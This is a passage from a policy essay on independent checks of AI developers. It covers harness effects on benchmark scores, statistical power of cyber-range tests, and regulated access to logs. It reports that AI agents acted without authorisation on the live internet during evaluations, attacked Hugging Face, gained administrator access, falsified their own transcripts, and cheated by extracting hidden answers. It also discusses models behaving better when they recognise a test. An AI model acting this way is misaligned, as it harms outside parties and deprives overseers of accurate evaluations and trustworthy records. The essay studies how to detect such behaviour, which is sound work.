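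According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported the access herself.

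OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said the three people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation found a significant breach of trust. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

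The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models and wanted to see the researchers' messages to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked at Redwood and helped METR analyse the Hugging Face records. Balesni and Korbak had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app OpenAI hadn't approved. OpenAI said this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters, and all three researchers deny sharing it with anyone outside the company.

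It isn't clear from the public statements whether OpenAI had good grounds. Even an investigation into a real leak can frighten honest employees. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, though he is in a dispute with the company. If he is right, OpenAI's staff may tell later evaluators less, and interviews that turn up no problems would be weaker evidence that there are none.

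Korbak wants clear rules on how employees may communicate with auditors. The rules could list approved channels, protect anyone who uses them, and give evaluators a way to report interference. They would help OpenAI too, because it could then discipline a leaker without appearing to punish someone for cooperating with an audit.

### A market of licensed verifiers

Some researchers and campaigners want private verifiers to check AI developers under government supervision. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has proposed one version. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar one in 2023. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license independent organisations to verify them. Developers could choose to join, and those that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 follows much the same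 plan.

Scholl argues that this market would lead verifiers to do only the minimum the government required, because they earn money when developers choose them, and developers want approval quickly and cheaply. Customers might not object, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought it. Homebuyers want strict fire codes because their own house could burn down, but a company buying an AI model may see light checks as a sign that the developer is focusing on useful features.

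He also doubts that penalties would keep verifiers honest. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. A similar shortage of AI verifiers could make a regulator reluctant to revoke a verifier's licence.

Supporters of the plan expect the government's role to prevent this. The government sets the standard, so a verifier can't lower it, and a verifier whose clients keep failing it can lose its licence. According to Scholl, Freedman also thinks separate verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Competition would encourage verifiers to develop better tests. Hadfield and Clark's version would let verifiers impose penalties on developers, so a verifier could punish a client without giving up all the client's fees.

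The Gujarat experiment supports Scholl on one point. Auditors there already needed certificates that the regulator could withdraw, but false reports were routine. The threat of losing a certificate was weak because the regulator barely examined the reports. Licensing AI verifiers could fail in the same way unless someone independently repeats part of their work. An outcome standard is particularly hard to enforce if the outcome is a rare catastrophe, since a careless verifier could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong.

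Scholl also objects that assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The experiment suggests an answer. Auditors in Gujarat couldn't compete for plants by being lenient, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A licensing body could similarly assign verifiers to developers, pay the verifiers from a levy on the industry, and give more work to those whose results hold up when someone else repeats the tests.

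Assigning verifiers to developers, rather than letting developers choose them, would require enough qualified verifiers and a common method for judging their accuracy. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". If developers get protection from lawsuits before anyone can tell a careful verifier from a lenient one, they will have a stronger reason to look for a lenient one, and people harmed by their models may find it harder to sue.

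## Repeating the tests independently

In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated some of the auditors' pollution readings. The equivalent in AI is to rerun a safety test under the control of someone other than the developer. An outsider can do this in three ways, depending on the question they want to answer.

| Procedure | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider reruns a developer's own test | Whether the published number is right for that test | Whether the test was any good, and how a competitor's model would do on it |
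| One tester runs a common test on several developers' models | How the models differ under the same conditions | Whether those conditions suit one model better |
| Several institutes run the same test on the same model | How much the result depends on the tester | Whether the test measures the danger people care about |

In the earlier invented example, an outsider who reran developer A's test exactly would get about 22% again, confirming the figure even though the weak harness lowered it. Rerunning developer B's test would expose its selective reporting. To find that both models succeed 30% of the time, the outsider would have to run them in the same good harness.

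### What the tester has to match

To repeat a result, a tester needs the same questions, model version, settings and scoring rule. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) show how much an ordinary setting can matter. They put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface programmers use, with web search on and off, three times in each condition.

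The website and the API differed by only 2 to 3 points in accuracy. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark it reversed whether the website or the API scored higher. In the least consistent condition, the model changed its answer between runs on 21% of the questions. A tester who scores 5 points below the developer therefore can't conclude that the developer's figure is wrong without knowing whether the developer used the website or the API and whether search was on.

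Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) switched them off for American models when comparing those models' cyber capabilities with those of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Their results show roughly the most the American models could do, which is more than a customer would get from the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

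The token limit in a test can affect whether two models appear to differ. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, under this limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for five of the six. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, but accepts that it understates what they can do. Recent models gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so even giving every model the same number of tokens affects how they compare.

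### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It requires a model to learn and plan over many steps, as a cyberattack does, though it isn't a safety test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

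| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 points when OpenAI's features were off, but hardly mattered when they were on. A system card that disclosed the effort level but not the harness would leave out the more important of the two.

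Public discussion of the scores stopped mentioning the harness almost immediately. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the gap was 55 points, not 92. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes an ARC Prize representative as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but the quotation doesn't mention that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness.

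In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the Standard harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI argues that its settings are fairer because they match how people use its models in its own products.

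That is a reasonable argument about what Sol can do, but it doesn't establish how Sol compares with other developers' models. OpenAI's comparison covered only its own model, and a competitor's model might gain just as much from the competitor's own features. ARC Prize now reports labeled results from both harnesses. The Standard score is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter score is better for judging whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, because an attacker will use whichever setup works best.

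### Safety scores in different harnesses

Harnesses can change safety scores as well as puzzle scores. In Gringras's study of six models, two of the three harnesses each lowered average measured safety by 0.8 points. The third, which splits questions among copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one fewer safe answer in every 14.

Much of that drop may have little to do with how safe the models were. When the harness split up multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. The scoring rule also mattered. A simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Someone who repeated the study with the same models and questions but recognised refusals differently could reach the opposite conclusion.

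*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) compared more models and harnesses and found that the harness had less effect. It ran 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, with five harnesses and three levels of effort, for 53,100 runs in total. The tests checked whether the work was correct and whether the model had avoided harmful or forbidden steps, such as revealing a private calendar entry. The choice of model explained 75.5% of the variation in safety failures across combinations of model and harness, and the choice of harness explained 4.7%.

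Some models have large differences that don't show in that average. The table gives the share of runs that failed at least one safety check, for one model from each of four developers.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11.8% | 13.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
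| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.4% | 10.3% | 11.9% | 10.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 16.4% | 25.8% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 27.3% |

Meta's model looks a little safer than Anthropic's in Pi and Codex, and much less safe in Claude Code. But in Claude Code, 18.9% of its runs left no files, and Koc and colleagues count such a run as failing every check, even though an assistant that produces nothing is useless rather than dangerous. Among runs that did leave files, the average failure rates in the five harnesses were nearly identical, between 14.3% and 14.7%.

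The failure rates are probably too high, because an AI judge graded most of the work and was strict about safety. When people regraded a sample, they agreed with 81 of the judge's 84 passes on safety checks but with only 10 of its 17 fails. Some of the safety checks also partly measured whether an answer was complete. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the 12 models compared. The ranking may still hold if the judge was equally strict with every model, but a second judge from another developer would be a useful check.

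### Ten runs each

Even a neutral tester who gives two models the same harness and budget can fail to tell them apart, because chance affects every score. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that a recent version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

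Twice as many successes looks like a clear lead. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If those nine successes had fallen among the 20 runs at random, the probability that Mythos Preview would get six or more is:

[C(10,6)×C(10,3) + C(10,7)×C(10,2) + C(10,8)×C(10,1) + C(10,9)×C(10,0)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

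Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Chance could equally have favored GPT-5.5, so the probability of a gap this large in either direction is twice the probability above, or about 0.37. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance. An approximate 95% interval for the true difference runs from a 60-point lead for Mythos Preview to a 12-point lead for GPT-5.5.

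The next table estimates how many runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level. The lower number in each range comes from the simplest formula and the higher one includes a correction for small samples. For the cost, it uses the roughly $85 that a full-length run on a cyber range cost with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

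| True success rates | Runs needed per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 42 to 49 | About $3,600 to $4,200 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 to 376 | About $30,000 to $32,000 |

With ten runs per model, a test would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight, even if the true success rates were 60% and 30%. The smaller difference is more realistic among the leaders, because by July the best two models on this range had finished 7 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. Telling these two apart would cost a little over $60,000 in total at those prices, before staff time, which is about a fifth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a basic audit. Newer models may cost more to run.

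Ten runs are enough to tell two models apart when the gap is very large. Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts, and if two models were equally good, the probability of a gap as wide as 7 against 1 would be about 0.02. The number of steps completed gives more information than pass or fail. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. But the steps aren't independent tests, because a model that gets stuck at step 17 never gets to try step 25.

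Results can also differ between versions of a model that share a name. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview it tested finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.5's 3 of 10 suggests the models are equal, but the later version of Mythos Preview seems to be ahead. GPT-5.5's score had also changed from the 2 of 10 that Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave as AISI's result. With only 10 attempts, one more success raises the success rate by 10 percentage points.

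Extra runs would show more reliably which model is better at this range, but not which is better at cyberattacks in general. Axios also reported that GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos Preview on various capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. A regulator that wanted to rank the two models would do better to spend some of its budget on more kinds of test.

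### More than one tester

If only one institute runs the common test, readers can't tell how much the scores depend on that institute. Suppose two institutes each test models from developers C and D, with enough runs that chance hardly affects the scores. The first gets 60% for C and 30% for D. The second gets 50% and 20%, perhaps because it uses a weaker harness. Both find that C's model scores 30 points higher, so the ranking looks sound. But if a rule required extra safeguards for models scoring above 55%, C would need them under the first institute's results but not the second's.

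Governments have begun to test AI models together. An international network of AI safety institutes held its first joint exercise in November 2024, on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The British and American institutes also evaluated Kimi K3 jointly and published a single set of results. Readers can use those results to compare Kimi K3 with other models, but not to see whether the institutes would have agreed if each had worked alone.

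Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Competitors have a reason to choose tests on which their own models do well, so agreement between them is particularly informative. If both companies found the same model safer, self-interest could explain only the result from that model's developer.

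Shared instructions would make it easier to combine results from different testers. Encarnación and colleagues note that CAISI released draft guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations of language models in January 2026. They object that evaluators commonly ask each question once, through the API alone, and report only accuracy. A good standard would have testers repeat each question and report how much the answers varied. Two developers' results still wouldn't be comparable unless both developers ran the same test.

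### Checking what developers said

Outsiders have rarely repeated developers' safety tests exactly. In the benchmark survey described earlier, nearly every pair of model and benchmark had results from only one party. SecureBio retested two OpenAI models on virology, but in a harder format. The retest therefore showed a difference that OpenAI's test had missed, but it didn't check OpenAI's number. Outsiders have more often tested the general claim that a developer's number was meant to support.

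Mythos Preview is a good example. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it considered it so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026)

AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, when no model could solve any before April 2025. But a few weeks later, GPT-5.5 came close to it on the same range. The outside tests therefore also showed that Anthropic's lead was small or short-lived, which readers could not have learned from Anthropic's claims about its own model.

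The same tests can show that GPT-6 Astra is good at attacking weak networks, but they can't yet confirm OpenAI's rating of it as Critical. That rating depends on Astra being able to attack "many well-protected systems", while AISI's range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. For this reason, AISI says it can't be sure Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A tester would need to run Astra on a similar range to show that it meets OpenAI's definition.

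### Secret and dangerous tests

Some tests are hard to share. If a tester publishes detailed questions about making a biological weapon, the questions may help someone make one. Developers could also train their models on published questions, deliberately or not, and the scores would rise without the models becoming more capable or safer. But if the questions stay secret, outsiders can't rerun the test.

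Testers can partly solve this problem by publishing some questions and holding back the rest. ARC Prize has public games and uses a "semi-private" set for its official scores. Koc and colleagues have designated 20 of their 100 tasks for release. Readers can then see what the test is like, and testers can use the hidden questions to check whether models do just as well on material that developers haven't seen. For the most dangerous subjects, a government institute could hold the questions and let a second institute repeat a sample of the tests. The public would still have to trust the institutes, but would no longer depend on a single one.

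Running a test can be dangerous too. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers switched off.

These counts of actions don't show that Mythos 5 is more than eight times as likely to break out of a test. A single run could include several actions, and a model given more of the 122 runs had more chances to misbehave. To compare the models, a reader would need the number of runs for each and the number in which it misbehaved. The incident is also a reason to leave tests like this one to a few testers with secure equipment, rather than encourage everyone to repeat them.

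### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test doesn't help if every tester makes the same mistake. Suppose two models each misbehave 10% of the time in ordinary use. The first usually recognises tests and misbehaves in only 2% of test runs, while the second recognises them less often and misbehaves in 6%. Ten institutes could run the same test and all agree that the first model is safer, when it is only better at recognising tests.

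This objection is a reason to make common tests look like normal work, but not to prefer developers' own tests, since it applies at least as strongly to those. Koc and colleagues based their tasks on more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants and placed each task among realistic files, typically 188. Testers can also use a model as a customer would, as Encarnación and colleagues did when they asked questions through the ChatGPT website without logging in. That makes it harder for the developer to treat the tester differently, although a model may still recognise questions from a well-known benchmark.

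A tester could also measure the problem by giving each model an obvious version of a test and a disguised one. In the example above, the first model's score would worsen more than the second's on the disguised version. If neither model's score changed much, readers could have more confidence in the ranking. This comparison works only if the models don't recognize the disguised version as a test, and disguising tests gets harder as models improve.

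### A common test may favour one developer

OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 applies to any common test, because someone has to choose the harness, the budget and the scoring rule. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) slightly, because it didn't adjust its setup to improve their performance. In ShellBench, small choices changed which harness ranked first. When Koc and colleagues removed the checks on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, OpenAI's Codex moved from fourth place to first.

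A tester could let each developer propose a harness before the test, within the same budget, and then run every model in every harness. No developer could complain that the tester had ignored its preferred setup, and readers could see whether the ranking depended on the harness. Doing this would cost several times as much as using one harness, so testers might reserve it for the models closest to a threshold.

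ShellBench's safety results give an idea of what readers would gain. Astra failed fewer safety checks than Claude Fable 5.2 in all five harnesses, including Anthropic's own Claude Code. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the choice of harness can't explain the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Muse Wonder Full in three harnesses and worse in two, so readers can't reliably rank those two models without knowing which harness will be used.

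## Giving outsiders regulated access to logs

Regulated log access is a legal right for a regulator or an approved outsider to inspect a developer's records under set conditions. Outsiders need these records to learn what a model did in a past training run or how the developer's staff reacted to a warning, because a test only shows what the model does during the test. In 2026, outside evaluators who saw such records mostly did so because the developer had agreed.

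### Which record can check which claim

| Record | A claim it can help to check | How it can be incomplete or selected |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts (everything a model wrote and did in a test) | "The model succeeded in 22% of attempts" | The developer may leave out discarded runs or hand over only the transcripts that match a search |
| Use and monitoring logs | "Our monitors catch misuse" | Developers may delete old logs to protect privacy, and alerts leave out whatever the monitors missed |
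| Incident records | "We had no serious incidents this year" | They cover only events that someone noticed and considered serious |
| Training and compute records | "We trained no larger model in secret" | Work on computers outside the main system may be missing |
| Decision minutes | "We reviewed the risks before release" | Staff may decide in a chat or a call and write the minutes afterwards |

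Incident records can be far less complete than the transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had to search those transcripts to find four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. If the company had said in the spring that it knew of no such incident, the statement would have been honest but misleading.

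One person reading a transcript a minute without stopping would need about 915 years to read 481 million transcripts, so software has to do most of the searching. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless transcripts, people would have about 4,800 false alarms to read.

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation transcripts in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The review uncovered the attempted break-ins. A competitor that never searched its transcripts would have a shorter list of incidents and might look safer. To compare two lists, a reader needs to know how many transcripts each company searched, what period they came from, and how often the company's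 search software finds incidents planted as a test.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The fullest outside look at a developer's logs so far followed that July attack. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint one, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. Greenblatt (2026), who works for Redwood, also published a summary under the same title as the joint report, but it draws on the same investigation, so it isn't a third opinion.

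| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Time | From the alert on 19 July to publication | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Period covered | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Records | Its own systems and alerts, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike | Over 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning |
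| People | Its own staff | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth |
| Terms | Control over its own report | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| What it could examine | When warnings arrived, how staff responded and which systems the agents reached | Which models took part, how many agents, and the reasons they gave |
| What it left out | The exact prompt, according to Forlini | Safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's response |

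Both reports identify the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the work. Wijk and colleagues also estimate that the internal model did about 95% of it and that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the test, and writes that agents inferred Hugging Face might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. By these labels, most agents had both motives and the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, but Wijk and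 colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

A reader comparing developers would probably care more about how OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test on 27 June, and that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They made some fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But readers have only OpenAI's word for this account, because its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded its safeguards and its own investigation, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

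Hugging Face's logs provide some independent evidence. OpenAI connected the two companies' investigations partly because credentials it had found on an outside account matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. A developer can't edit a victim's logs, so they are a useful check on the developer's description of events, although they only cover what happened on the victim's side.

### How a selection of transcripts can mislead

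On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

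OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, some of which the team already had. This time the team traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in its collection. It concludes that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because a true share of about 95% could produce the same result by chance. Some transcripts broke off early or had gaps, so the team estimates that it could see a bit over 90% of what happened on the message board.

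Wijk and colleagues could measure the gap only because they had two overlapping records, the messages and the transcripts. An investigator with only the transcripts might have mistaken the original selection for the complete set. A rule on log access should therefore give investigators a second record to check against, or let them run the search themselves.

From the larger collection, the investigators also learned on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the collection, contained false entries. All the false entries they found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler tampering and found none, but they can't rule it out.

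The investigators also had too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception, but aren't confident that they would have caught it. Using another developer's model would have removed this conflict of interest, but would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's model read its secrets.

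OpenAI's terms of access also capped direct quotations from the models' reasoning at 30, so the team had to paraphrase the rest. Wijk and colleagues say they mentioned every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected judgment calls in the drafting, although they stand by their claims.

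The agreement also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR has proposed that outsiders investigate whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR's later work at Anthropic partly shows what deeper access adds. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning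 threshold. METR's review of the February report had mainly faulted Anthropic's argument. With the non-public data, METR could also form a view on whether the models had reached the threshold.

### One set of runs, three results

Even complete and accurate logs don't settle what a result means. METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

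When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
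| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The intervals for the lower two overlap, but chance can't explain the difference between them, because all three estimates come from the same runs. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

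The rule for scoring cheating can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two developers' models each attempt 100 tasks. Model C solves 40 without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. Model D solves 50 and never cheats. Model C ranks higher, 60 to 50, if cheating counts as success, but Model D ranks higher, 50 to 40, if cheating counts as failure.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Model C | Model D |
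|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 50% |
| Discard | 50% | 50% |
| Count as successes | 60% | 50% |

If the developers could choose a scoring rule after seeing the logs, C's developer would count cheating as success and D's would count it as failure, and each could defend its choice. A customer who wants reliable work has reason to count cheating as failure, while an official worried about what a model can do by any means may want cheating attempts reported separately. The tester should choose the main scoring rule before the runs begin and publish the number of cheating attempts so that readers can recalculate the score.

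Testers who agree on the rule may still apply it differently. They have to define cheating and detect it, and a model that hides its cheating better gets a higher score under METR's standard rule. METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers would therefore also need the same instructions and the same method of detection.

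### Legal access in Europe

EU law provides two ways to get access to company records without an invitation from the company. The European Commission can get access to AI developers' information and models, and academic researchers can get access to data from large online platforms.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that providers of general-purpose models have to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. This information could include test transcripts or incident records. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission made its first binding requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers took effect.

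Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its advisory scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, who must be qualified and independent of AI providers. The Commission has more power than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, because it decides what to ask and can fine a provider that refuses.

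Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and anyone working for it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. This may make developers more willing to hand over sensitive logs, but the public may learn little from them. The Commission could help readers compare models without revealing secrets by asking every provider for the same records and publishing the results in a common form. The Act lets it request these records but doesn't require it to publish a comparison.

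The Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of large platforms, also lets researchers apply for non-public data under Article 40. They can use it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures platforms take against those risks. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, vets the applications. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data, explain how they will keep it secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

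The coordinator then sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform can do so if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets, but it must propose another way to meet the request. For sensitive personal data, the coordinator can require researchers to work in a secure computing environment instead of taking a copy.

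This route for vetted researchers opened only in October 2025, so its record is short. Early enforcement concerned an easier obligation in the same article, to give researchers access to data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made that access too burdensome. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstacles to researchers' access. If platforms resist sharing public posts, AI developers will probably resist sharing transcripts that contain trade secrets.

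Article 40 covers large platforms and search engines, not AI developers' test records as such. A similar law for AI would take the choice of investigator away from developers, who make that choice under voluntary schemes. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be suitably skilled and independent, for example by not owning shares in the company or receiving funding from it. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and no outside body vets its choice of evaluators.

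### Reading on site and testing in sealed hardware

Developers can protect their secrets by making outsiders read the records on company premises, as OpenAI did. Outsiders then see the original material, but the developer controls what leaves the building. Illinois will let developers require this of auditors.

Investigators who write without access to the records can produce a less accurate report, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues finished much of their writing where they couldn't consult the records. They lost track of which agent had produced one quotation, and couldn't confirm whether another agent had carried out a plan the report describes. Investigators could avoid some of these problems if they had the right to return and check their final draft against the records.

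For running tests, there is an alternative that reveals less to either side. Christoph Schnabl and co-authors describe it in *Attestable Audits* (2025). It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The procedure works roughly like this:

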